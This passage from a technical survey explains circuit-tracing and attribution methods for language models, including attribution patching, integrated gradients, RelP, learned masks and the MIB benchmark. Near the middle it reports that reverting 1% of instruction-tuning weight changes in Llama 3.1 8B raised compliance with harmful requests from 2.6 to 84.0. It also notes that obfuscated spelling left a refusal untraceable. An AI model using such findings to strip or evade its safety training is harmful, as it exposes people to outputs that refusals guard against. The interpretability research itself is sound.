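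But the graph then shows what the model moved between tokens, not why it attended to those tokens. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it continued with "Sally". The graph had a strong connection from the earlier "Sally" to the answer but didn't show how the model picked out that word. On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this made their graphs "essentially useless".

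### Attributing attention to queries and keys

Kamath and colleagues explain the attention scores themselves. Before the model turns them into weights, the score between a query position $q$ and a key position $k$ is roughly $r_q^\top W_{QK}\, r_k$, where $W_{QK}$ is another fixed matrix. If SAEs have already rewritten each $r$ as a sum of features, the product expands into one term for every pair of features:

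$$f_i(r_q)\, f_j(r_k)\; v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j$$

The biases and errors also contribute terms. A large positive term means that feature $i$ at the query position and feature $j$ at the key position together raise the score. With 100 active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 such terms for one pair of positions, so analysts sort them by size and read the largest.

Researchers also need to know which heads carried a given connection in the graph. Between two transcoder features several layers apart, information can pass through many chains of heads, and the number of chains grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues avoid these chains by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and connecting only features in adjacent layers, though several heads in the same layer can still carry one connection. Their method loses the transcoder's main advantage,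 which is that attributions through MLP blocks are linear. Without it, these attributions may hold only for inputs close to the prompt being studied.

In the "Aunt Sally" case, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the keys of 3 to 10% of the model's heads, without changing what the heads copied. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". The researchers suspect that they had to change so many heads because other heads compensate when one stops attending. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

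When the model is asked whether a banana is a given colour, some attention heads attend from "yellow" to "banana" when the two fit, and others from "red" to "banana" when they clash. The model does not seem to recall the banana's colour first and then compare. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in these heads' queries flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". A graph with frozen attention could not have shown this, because similar banana features feed both answers and the difference is in which heads carry them.

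A position's attention weight depends on how its score compares with the scores of all other positions, but the method doesn't automatically show why those scored lower. In the multiple-choice example, the model attended to the option with active "correct answer" features, but error terms hid how most of those features arose. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for interpretable parts directly in the space of queries and keys.

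### Replacing attention, or retraining it

OpenMOSS replaces attention layers as well as MLPs. Its substitute for attention, Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), learns a large set of attention units, each active on few inputs, much as a transcoder does for an MLP. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combines Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer model and recovers a clear graph of how the model continues a repeated sequence, though the model was too weak to show much else. In 2026 the team applied such "complete replacement models" to Qwen3-1.7B, an open model from Alibaba. Anyone can generate the graphs on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, through its *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*. Each attention unit appears as a node, with a list of the query and key features that explain where it attends.

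This puts the explanation of attention into the graph itself, but replacing more of the model risks adding more error. Kamath and colleagues tried two ways of adding attention features to transcoder graphs, including a substitute for attention layers. Error terms dominated the results, so they settled on the residual stream.

A more drastic remedy is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) adds a gate to each key-query pair in a trained model. Each gate controls whether one position can attend to another through one head. Further training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the model's prediction loss close to its original value. After this training, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its possible attention connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B used 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about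 2.29.

They then trained CLTs on the original and the sparse GPT-2, and compared graphs for the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". In the sparse model, five key-query pairs carried 80% of the attribution from the cluster of "large" features to the output "small". The original needed more than forty heads to reach 80%. Averaged over ten graphs, the sparse model needed 16 times fewer key-query pairs to account for 90% of a connection, and computing the attributions took minutes instead of hours.

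With only five pairs left, the team could examine what drove each one. Features for "opposite" and "large" shaped the keys, and features for quotation marks and similar tokens shaped the queries. Draye and colleagues see this as agreeing with Kamath and colleagues, who had studied a French version of the question in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The results only partly agree, because the "opposite" features in Haiku acted on the query side. The models and prompts differ, so both results could be right. Extra training may also change how a model does a task, so a simple circuit in the sparse GPT-2 doesn't prove that the original uses a denser version of the same circuit.

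### Faults of learned features

**Error terms** are the most visible fault because they appear in the graph. They feed into other nodes, but nothing feeds into them, so tracing stops there. The Pythia-70M SAEs missed 1 to 15% of variance, but even a low overall error can be concentrated where it matters most. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling and capitals, it refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Unusual inputs like this are often the ones safety investigators care about.

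**Feature splitting** means that a dictionary has many narrow features where an analyst wants one broad one. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku continues with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Larger dictionaries made the splitting worse, with each feature covering fewer cases. If an analyst averages attribution scores over many prompts, a split concept can be missing from the results, because each narrow feature is active on only a few prompts and gets a low average.

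In **feature absorption**, a broad feature fails to activate on some cases it should cover because narrower features activate instead. For example, a "US cities" feature may not activate on New York or Los Angeles, which have features of their own. Training favours this because it penalises two active features more than one. An analyst who ablates the "US cities" feature on a prompt about New York will see no effect, and may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the fact that New York is a US city. Several groups have proposed "Matryoshka" SAEs, which keep broad and narrow features in nested sets, to address both splitting and absorption.

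**Seed dependence** means that the features an SAE learns vary with the random numbers training starts from. In 2025 Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the same data from one MLP block of Llama 3 8B, changing nothing but the random seed. Only 30% of the features were shared. TopK SAEs varied more than ReLU ones. If a concept is missing from one dictionary, the model may still represent it. An important circuit is worth tracing again with a second dictionary, or with raw neurons, which don't depend on a dictionary's seed.

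A graph of active features can also miss a cause when the behaviour depends on a feature being inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that known names suppress, so explaining why it answers a question may mean explaining why those features are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan and an invented "Michael Batkin" and keeping features that were active on at least one of the two.

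### Open dictionaries

Because training is expensive, many researchers use dictionaries that others have released. Neuronpedia hosts a large number of them, including most of these:

| Makers | Model | Units |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-2 small | SAE features |
| Google DeepMind (Gemma Scope) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | SAE features |
| OpenMOSS (Llama Scope) | Llama 3.1 8B | SAE features at all three sites |
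| EleutherAI | Llama 3.1 8B | TopK SAE features |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | SAE features |
| Hanna and Piotrowski | Qwen3-4B | Per-layer transcoder features |
| OpenMOSS (Llama Scope 2) | Qwen3-1.7B | Transcoder features and Lorsa units |

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, the successor to its first suite, in 2025. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the open transcoders for the Qwen3 family have 163,840 features per layer regardless of model size. Features for a small Qwen3 model may therefore be split more finely than those for a large one. The open-source library circuit-tracer builds graphs from both per-layer transcoders and CLTs. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) announced that circuit-tracer also accepts TopK transcoders trained at Meta.

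Fewer CLTs are available. Draye, Lei and colleagues found it too expensive to train one for OLMo-7B, and the largest open CLT they knew of was for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. For bigger open models, an analyst without a large computing budget will usually have to choose between SAEs, per-layer transcoders and raw neurons.

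## Computing the attribution scores

Measuring indirect effects exactly requires running the model once per unit, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically use an SAE with two million features. Most researchers therefore estimate the effects from gradients, and some train a mask to select the units that matter.

The amount of computation these methods require depends on how many forward and backward passes they use. A forward pass runs the model from input to output, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes roughly twice as much computation.

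### Attribution patching

Consider the metric as a function of one unit's activation $a$, while the model recomputes everything downstream. Close to the unit's value on the clean prompt, a straight line approximates this function:

$$m(a_{\text{patch}}) \approx m(a_{\text{clean}}) + \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a_{\text{clean}}} (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Subtracting $m(a_{\text{clean}})$ from both sides leaves the indirect effect on the left and an estimate of it on the right:

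$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{atp}} = \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a_{\text{clean}}} (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

The estimate is the gradient times the change in activation. One forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass from the metric gives the gradients. These three passes score every unit in the model, however many there are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a Texas feature has an activation of 4 on the Dallas prompt and 0.5 on the Oakland prompt, and its gradient is 0.8. Its score is 0.8 × (0.5 − 4) = −2.8, close to the exact effect of −3 in the earlier example. With a single prompt and zero as the replacement value, one forward pass is enough, and the score is minus the activation times the gradient.

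Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching for language models in 2022. Arora and colleagues point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that attribution patching is the same calculation as "input times gradient", a 2017 technique for finding which parts of an input drive a network's output.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing use a version in which the replacement value is an average. Let $x$ be the whole activation vector at one token, $\bar x$ its average over a wide range of prompts, $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to $x$, and $v_i$ the direction of feature $i$. The score is

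$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot v_i)\,\big((x - \bar x)\cdot v_i\big)$$

The score approximates how much removing the feature would raise the loss, so a positive score means the feature made the completion more likely. Computing it takes only two dot products per feature. But the formula skips the SAE's encoder, so a feature that is inactive in the SAE can still get a nonzero score if $x$ lies partly along its direction.

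### Flat gradients

The straight-line approximation is poor when the function curves between the two values. Take a metric that is the sigmoid of one activation, $m = \sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose $a$ is 6 on the clean prompt and ablation sets it to 0. The metric falls from 0.998 to 0.5, so the true effect is about −0.50.

At $a = 6$ the curve is almost flat, with a slope of about 0.0025. Attribution patching multiplies this by −6 and gets −0.015, which is 34 times too small. This error is due to saturation: the unit has already pushed the metric close to its maximum, where small changes in the activation barely affect it. The slope is a hundred times steeper at $a = 0$, but attribution patching uses only the slope at $a = 6$. If the clean and patch values were swapped, the estimate would be 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, three times too large.

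This kind of error can distort the ranking of units, which is what analysts mostly care about, because it shrinks the scores of saturated units more than those of units that affect the metric by other routes. For example, a unit with a true effect of −0.03 and a constant slope would outrank the saturated unit that accounts for half the metric.

Saturation can affect attention inside the model as well as probability metrics, because the softmax formula turns attention scores into weights that sum to 1. If a head already gives nearly all its weight to one token, small changes to the scores barely alter the weights. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two types of failure that make attribution patching miss important components, and proposed a corrected version and a way to bound the probability of remaining misses. Even the uncorrected version significantly outperformed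 the other fast approximations they tested.

For SAE features, the errors seem concentrated near the input. Marks and colleagues compared attribution patching's estimates with exact effects on 30 sentences from one of their verb-form tasks. The estimates were generally accurate, but they were too low for features in the first MLP block and the early residual stream. Early features act through almost every later layer, so the linear approximation can go wrong in more places.

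### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, replace the single gradient with an average of gradients at $N$ points between the two values:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})\, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a_{\text{patch}} + \frac{k}{N}(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{patch}})}$$

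By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the average slope over an interval times the interval's length equals the total change. The estimate for a single unit therefore approaches the exact effect as the number of points grows. Marks and colleagues use ten points, starting from the patch value. In the sigmoid example, these are $a$ = 0, 0.6, 1.2 and so on up to 5.4.

| Method | Estimated effect |
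|---|---|
| Exact ablation | −0.498 |
| Attribution patching | −0.015 |
| Integrated gradients, ten points from 0 to 5.4 | −0.572 |
| Integrated gradients, ten points from 0.6 to 6 | −0.423 |
| Integrated gradients, 100 points from 0 to 5.94 | −0.505 |

The first set of ten points overshoots because it includes the steepest point, 0, and leaves out the flattest, 6. Arora and colleagues' study of Llama neurons starts one step later and includes the clean value, which would give the estimate of −0.42. Both estimates are much closer than the one from attribution patching.

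Integrated gradients saves computation because one run can move many units at the same time, such as all the SAE features at one site. For a single unit, one exact ablation would take less computation than ten gradients. Moving units together also changes what the scores mean. Suppose that the metric is $\sigma(a+b)$ and both activations are 3. Ablating either alone changes the metric by −0.045, because the other keeps it high, and ablating both changes it by −0.498. Attribution patching gives each feature −0.007. Integrated gradients, with enough points, moves both activations together and gives each −0.249, half of the joint effect. It therefore gives large scores to redundant features that ablating one at a time would nearly miss, but the score no longer estimates the effect of one feature by itself.

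A single run can't move two units this way if one is downstream of the other. Marks and colleagues therefore handle the sites in sequence, so the number of backward passes is the number of points times the number of successive sites. Ten points and 18 successive sites require 180 backward passes. This was practical because their models were small.

One can instead interpolate between the token vectors of the clean and patch prompts and recompute every later activation, which takes only $N$ backward passes for the whole model. Conductance is the principled way to score internal units along this path. At each step, it multiplies the unit's gradient by the unit's change over that step, then adds up the results. A common shortcut averages the gradients first and multiplies the average by the unit's total change. Arora and colleagues call the shortcut mathematically incorrect but found that it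 strongly agrees with conductance in practice. Expected gradients reduces the computation further by using one random point on the path for each example and relying on averaging over many examples.

### RelP

RelP (relevance patching) keeps attribution patching's three passes but changes how the backward pass works. It borrows from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method from 2015 that starts with the output and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, so that the total stays the same. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, multiply the change in activation by a coefficient from this procedure instead of by the gradient. The forward pass stays as it was. In the backward pass, four kinds of operation get special treatment:

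| Operation | Rule in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalisation, $x / s(x)$ | Treat the scale $s(x)$ as a constant |
| Activation function, $x\, h(x)$ | Treat $h(x)$ as a constant |
| Attention, $\sum_s A_{ts}\, v_s$ | Treat the weights $A_{ts}$ as constants |
| Product of two activations, $u\,w$ | Halve the gradient |

The second rule covers the nonlinear functions in most current models, because GELU and SiLU both have the form $x\,h(x)$. SiLU, which is $x\,\sigma(x)$, reaches its minimum of −0.28 near $x = -1.28$, where the gradient is zero. Attribution patching would therefore give the input a score of zero, although setting the input to zero would raise the output by 0.28. RelP holds $\sigma(x)$ at 0.22 and multiplies it by the change in the input, 1.28, which gives 0.28. The rule is exact for this step when the replacement value is zero and approximate otherwise.

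Multiplying each input by its gradient counts a product of two inputs twice. Suppose that $u = 3$ and $w = 4$, so the product is 12. The gradient with respect to $u$ is 4, and multiplying it by $u$ gives 12. The same calculation for $w$ also gives 12, so the two scores add up to 24. Halving each score to 6 restores the right total. Llama models have such a product in every MLP block, so without halving, the score for a path through ten blocks would be 1,024 times too large.

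Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of prompts from the name-picking task, in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP improved on attribution patching most for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In Pythia-70M, RelP found circuits of SAE features that were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, with less computation.

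Arora and colleagues, who developed RelP independently, compared it with ten-step integrated gradients on the verb-form tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. It did better in almost all settings with one backward pass instead of ten, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP helped only slightly with SAE features on MLP outputs and not at all with SAE features on the residual stream.

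Like attribution graphs with frozen attention, RelP misses units that work by changing where the model attends. AttnLRP, a related method, passes credit through the queries and keys and halves it at each product. GIM, another related method, addresses saturation by making the softmax less extreme in the backward pass.

### Getting gradients to SAE features

An SAE is a separate network, so an ordinary backward pass through the model doesn't reach its features. Marks and colleagues solve this in three steps:

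1. **Put the SAE into the forward pass.** At each site, replace the activation $x$ with its SAE features plus the bias and the error term $\epsilon$, so that a backward pass from the metric can reach the features.
2. **Stop the gradient at the error term.** The program computes $\epsilon$ as $x$ minus the reconstruction. Suppose that $x$ is 5 and the reconstruction is 4, so the error is 1. If a feature raises the reconstruction to 4.1, the recomputed error falls to 0.9 and the sum is still 5. Every feature would then have a gradient of exactly zero. Treating the error as a constant lets the sum rise to 5.1.
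3. **Pass the gradient through to earlier layers.** With the error held constant, the only way back to earlier layers is through the SAE's encoder, which distorts their gradients. The program therefore copies the gradient from just after the SAE to just before it, and earlier units get the same gradients as in the original model.

An analyst can also get these gradients from the unmodified model. By the chain rule, the gradient for feature $i$ is $\nabla_x m \cdot v_i$, so the analyst only needs to run the model, save the gradient at each site and take its dot product with each feature's direction.

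The error term also gets a score. It is a vector, so attribution patching takes the dot product of its gradient and its change, which gives one number for the whole error at that token.

### Learned masks

All the gradient methods so far score a unit while the model runs normally, or along a simple path to the ablated state. But in the circuit an analyst wants to build, most other units are ablated. Mask learning accounts for this by giving each unit a weight between 0 (fully ablated) and 1 (left unchanged), and using gradient descent to find weights that preserve the behaviour while keeping few units.

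Older versions add a penalty for each unit kept. The strength of the penalty needs tuning, training can be unstable, and each mask is for one circuit size, so comparing ten sizes takes ten masks. In September 2026 Arora and colleagues released Matryoshka Attribution, which drops the penalty and learns a ranking for all sizes together. It works as follows:

1. Give every unit a score $s_i$ of zero.
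2. Pick a pair of prompts and a random budget $k$, between 1 and one less than the number of units.
3. Turn the scores into weights $\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c)$, choosing the constant $c$ so that the weights add up to $k$.
4. Run the model on the clean prompt. Mix each unit's activation from two sources: $\alpha_i$ times what the unit now computes, plus $1 - \alpha_i$ times its value from the patch prompt.
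5. Compute a loss from the output, such as minus the logit difference, and use a backward pass to adjust the scores.
6. Repeat from step 2, typically 500 times for whole heads and MLP blocks and 5,000 times for neurons or SAE features.

Four units with scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3 get weights of about 0.95, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.05 with a budget of 2, and about 0.71, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01 with a budget of 1. A smaller budget lowers every weight but never changes their order, so the circuit for a smaller budget fits inside the circuit for a larger one like a Russian doll, which is where the name comes from.

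Under plain gradient descent, each update changes a score in proportion to

$$\alpha_i (1-\alpha_i)\,(e_i - \bar e)$$

where $e_i$ is the gradient times the change in activation for unit $i$ in the partly ablated model, with the sign chosen so that positive values help the behaviour, and $\bar e$ is a weighted average over all units. A unit's score rises if restoring it would help more than restoring the average unit. The factor $\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)$ is largest for units near the border between kept and ablated, where the ranking most needs settling.

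At the first step, every weight equals the budget divided by the number of units. Averaging over random budgets then averages the gradients along the path from fully ablated to intact, so the first update is a weighted form of integrated gradients. Later updates differ because the scores determine which other units are active.

This method requires a training run for every behaviour. It produces a ranking for a whole dataset rather than an explanation of one prompt, and the scores are not effect sizes. For single neurons and SAE features, the default setting of the Adam optimiser made the results much worse, because it discards most of the information about how large each gradient is.

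The same procedure can rank a model's weights, and can use grades for whole answers instead of a token-based metric. Arora and colleagues used it to find which changes between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B make the tuned model refuse harmful requests. Undoing the changes to 1% of the weights raised the tuned model's score for complying with such requests from 2.6 to 84.0. Its accuracy on a mathematics test fell only slightly, from 81.0% to 79.5%.

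### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (2025) introduced a public benchmark with a leaderboard and a private test set. It includes a contest for finding circuits in 12 combinations of task and model. The tasks are picking names, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and science questions, and the models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Each method ranks either components (attention heads and MLP blocks) or the connections between them. The benchmark then builds circuits from the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to 100%, and measures the faithfulness of each.

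The benchmark has two scores. CPR is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. CMD is the area between that curve and 1, and 0 is ideal. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding the parts that help a model do well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including unwanted behaviour. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to CMD because it penalises methods that correctly identify components working against the right answer. These components have large effects, so the method includes them in the circuit, which lowers faithfulness and worsens the score.

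Arora and colleagues point out that high CPR can hide poor faithfulness at some circuit sizes, because the logit difference has no upper limit and faithfulness far above 1 at other sizes can make up for it. CPR also gives little weight to small circuits, which are usually the ones people want to read. Circuits with more than half of the units take up half of the range, while those with under 1% take up less than a hundredth of it. A random ranking scores about 0.25 because the largest circuits contain nearly all the units.

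They therefore added a measure called compactness. It is the share of prompts on which the circuit prefers the right answer to the wrong one, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale so that small circuits count. These are the averages for ranking components on the benchmark's validation set:

| Method | Passes per task | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ablation, one at a time | 63,000–144,000 forward | 1.15 | 0.41 |
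| Input times gradient | 100–1,000 backward | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP | 100–1,000 backward | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 points | 500–5,000 backward | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points | 1,000–10,000 backward | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Expected gradients | 100–1,000 backward | 1.31 | 0.46 |
| AttnLRP | 100–1,000 backward | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Ordinary learned mask | 3,000 backward | 1.48 | 0.31 |
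| Matryoshka Attribution | 500 backward | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Exact ablation isn't the best method, even though the gradient methods are meant to approximate it. This is probably because ablation measures each unit's effect while all the others are active, whereas a circuit leaves most of them out. Restoring units one at a time did even worse, with a CPR of about 0.28, barely above a random ranking. High correlation with exact effects, as in the tests of RelP, therefore doesn't guarantee good circuits.

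RelP's low scores seem to come largely from how it handles attention, since AttnLRP uses similar rules outside attention and scores far higher. RelP does better at ranking connections. On Llama 3.1 8B, its average CMD of 0.08 tied for best with plain attribution patching, ahead of integrated gradients, while a random ranking scored 0.74. The correction by Kramár and colleagues made little difference to the ranking of components. CPR with the correction was within 0.03 of CPR without it in all eight cases with results for both, but the correction took up to 32 times as many backward passes.

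Matryoshka Attribution leads the official leaderboard, where it ranks connections, with an average CPR of 5.6 on the private test set against 1.95 for the runner-up. But a circuit that matched the model perfectly at every size would score 1. The method's circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does, because they keep what supports the answer and leave out what opposes it. Judged by CMD, the same circuits would score at least 4.6, much worse than a random ranking. The result is therefore strong evidence that the method finds units that promote an answer, but much weaker evidence that the circuits explain how the model balances opposing influences. An analyst who wants a close match to the full model could train the mask with a different loss, such as the KL divergence from the full model's output.

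The advantage in compactness is also small for whole components, where Matryoshka Attribution scored 0.48 against 0.47 for integrated gradients. For single neurons, integrated gradients did slightly better than the default version of Matryoshka Attribution but worse than a variant that samples small budgets more often. For SAE features on MLP outputs, Matryoshka Attribution had an average CPR of about 5.8, against 1.2 for integrated gradients.

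### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at a common task. The theorem is about a model's inputs, but an analyst can treat internal activations as the inputs to the rest of the model. The argument has five premises:

1. The method is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the output on the example and the average output on some baseline.
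2. The method is linear. If the model is just a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.
3. The user wants to know how the model behaves near the example, for instance whether the output rises or falls when one input increases slightly.
4. The baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood.
5. The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave the same way near the example and differently elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

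Therefore, no rule for reading the scores can reliably beat guessing across all the models in the class. Integrated gradients and SHAP, another popular method, are both complete and linear.

A score that satisfies completeness can't always show whether a model's output is rising or falling near the example. Suppose there is one input, with a value of 0 at the baseline and 6 in the example. One model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while another's rises from 0 to 2 at the midpoint and then falls to 1. Completeness requires a score of 1 for both, because both outputs start at 0 and end at 1, even though one is rising near the example and the other is falling. Adding more inputs with separate functions doesn't change this, because linearity keeps the first input's score the same.

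Integrated gradients can still be useful for estimating ablations despite the theorem. In the one-input case, a score of 1 correctly gives the effect of moving the input all the way to the baseline. But we can't infer from a positive score that turning a feature up a little will strengthen the behaviour, or from a score of zero that the model ignores the feature. Trained networks might be easier cases, since Bilodeau and colleagues judge a rule by the model on which it does worst. But they also found failures on average, for random polynomials and in experiments on eight standard datasets.

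Arora and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't apply to Matryoshka Attribution, because the method violates the first two premises, completeness and linearity. It isn't complete because adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so the scores' total is arbitrary. It also isn't linear. With only one unit, the budget fixes the unit's weight whatever its score, so training never moves the score from zero. Linearity would then require every score to be zero in any model that is a sum of separate functions.

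The method falls outside the proof's premises, but this only shows that the proof doesn't rule it out. Their stronger reply is that training a mask does roughly what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, which is to define the task precisely and test the model on it directly many times, instead of relying on scores with attractive mathematical properties. Each training step runs the model with a different set of units ablated and measures the loss. The learned ranking is therefore informative about keeping and removing units, but an analyst who wants to know what happens when a feature becomes twice as active still has to run that experiment.

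## Building a circuit from the scores

An attribution method gives every unit a score for every prompt. To turn the scores into a circuit, an analyst has to combine them across prompts, decide which units to keep, and often work out how those units connect. Marks and colleagues do this for SAE features in five steps, and later methods mostly vary the details:

1. Score every feature and error term at every token position in every prompt.
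2. Combine the scores across prompts.
3. Keep the units whose combined score, ignoring its sign, exceeds a node threshold.
4. Score the connections (edges) between those units.
5. Keep the connections whose score exceeds an edge threshold.

### Combining scores across prompts

In templated data, a given position plays the same role in every prompt. In prompts like "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the second word is always the subject and the fifth is always a distracting noun. Marks and colleagues therefore treat the same feature at two positions as two nodes, and average each node's score over the prompts. A feature can help at one position and hurt at another. A plural-noun feature on "secretaries" pushes the model towards the right verb, "have", but in "The secretary near the cars", the same feature is active on "cars" and pushes towards the wrong verb. Adding the two effects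 together might make the feature look unimportant.

In ordinary text, the word at a given position has no fixed role, so Marks and colleagues add up a feature's scores over all positions in a prompt before averaging over prompts. Each feature therefore appears only once in the circuit. The circuit doesn't show where the feature acts, and effects with opposite signs at different positions can cancel. With either kind of data, effects can also cancel across prompts, since a feature that scores +2 on half of them and −2 on the other half averages zero.

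### Scoring the connections

A unit's score measures its total effect on the metric, but a connection's score should measure only one unit's direct effect on another. An ordinary gradient between two units also includes indirect effects, so the analyst has to remove them.

Suppose that unit $u$ feeds unit $d$ directly and also through an intermediate unit $k$, with $d = 2u + 3k$ and $k = 0.5u$. The gradient of $d$ with respect to $u$ is 3.5, of which 1.5 runs through $k$. Only the remaining 2 belongs to the connection from $u$ to $d$. Marks and colleagues subtract the indirect part and convert the rest into an effect on the metric:

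$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\left(\frac{\partial d}{\partial u} - \sum_k \frac{\partial d}{\partial k}\,\frac{\partial k}{\partial u}\right)(u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

If the metric's gradient with respect to $d$ is 0.4 and $u$ changes by −5, the score is 0.4 × 2 × (−5) = −4. Without the subtraction, the score would be −7, and the −3 that passes through $k$ would count again in the connections to and from $k$.

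The routes to subtract depend on the model's layout. In Pythia-70M, the attention and MLP blocks of a layer run in parallel, so a feature in the residual stream can affect the next layer's stream by staying in the stream, through the attention block, or through the MLP block. Marks and colleagues subtract the last two. In GPT-2, the MLP block also takes the attention block's output as input, which adds a route through both blocks.

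Error terms need an extra step because each one is a vector, with 512 entries in Pythia-70M, and differentiating every entry separately would take 512 backward passes. Marks and colleagues first multiply the vector by the metric's gradient, which gives a single number, so they need only one more pass.

One can also block the indirect routes in advance by stopping the gradient at everything in between. Ameisen and colleagues do this for transcoder features by stopping gradients at every MLP output and holding attention and rescaling fixed, so only direct, linear routes remain. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *circuit-tracer* that the weights are exact under these conditions, and that one backward pass from a feature gives all its incoming connections.

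Arora and colleagues tested whether removing the indirect routes matters for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which gives up to 500,000 possible connections per prompt, and ranked the connections in three ways. RelP with stopped gradients, which measures direct effects, did best, reaching over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 connections. Integrated gradients and RelP without stopped gradients both did worse.

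To compare connections across the whole circuit, they calculate how much of the target's attribution score comes through each one. If a Dallas neuron supplies 1.5 of a Texas neuron's activation of 3, and the Texas neuron's score is 0.8, the connection gets half of that score, 0.4.

### Thresholds and pruning

The simplest node threshold is a fixed number. In their main verb-form circuits, Marks and colleagues use 0.1 for nodes and 0.01 for connections. Arora and colleagues use a relative threshold for the capitals questions, keeping neurons that account for at least 0.5% of the metric.

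For graphs of single prompts, Ameisen and colleagues prune by cumulative influence. Let $A_{ij}$ be the share of node $i$'s input that comes directly from node $j$, ignoring signs. The matrix $A^2$ then gives the shares that arrive in two steps, $A^3$ those that arrive in three, and so on. Adding them all up gives the total influence of each node on every other:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

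The algorithm sorts nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top nodes that together account for 80% of the total. It then scores each remaining connection by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence, and keeps the top 98%.

This rule favours long chains. Suppose that the output gets 75% of its input from a Texas feature and 25% from a "capital" feature, and that the Texas feature gets 80% of its input from a Dallas feature and 20% from an error term. Leaving out the input tokens, the influences are:

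| Node | Influence on the output | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.75 | 43% |
| Dallas | 0.60 | 77% |
| Capital | 0.25 | 91% |
| Error term | 0.15 | 100% |

A threshold of 80% removes the "capital" feature from the graph, although that feature supplies a quarter of the output's input. The Dallas feature stays because the scores count the same path for both it and the Texas feature. Ignoring signs also makes two strong inputs look influential even when they cancel each other out.

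Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary. They chose them by hand to get graphs that people could read, and typically keep only about one connection in 500. This is what different node thresholds do to the graph for a prompt about an acronym:

| Node threshold | Nodes | Graph completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

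Graph completeness, which counts pruned nodes as errors here, falls steadily as more nodes are pruned, with no obvious cutoff. The ranking is better supported than the cutoff. On 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that ablating the first had on the second.

Arora and colleagues also pruned their circuits by hand, removing 12 neurons because they appeared for every dataset and at many token positions. This makes the circuits easier to read, but a neuron that is always active may still be necessary for the behaviour.

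### Verb agreement in Pythia-70M

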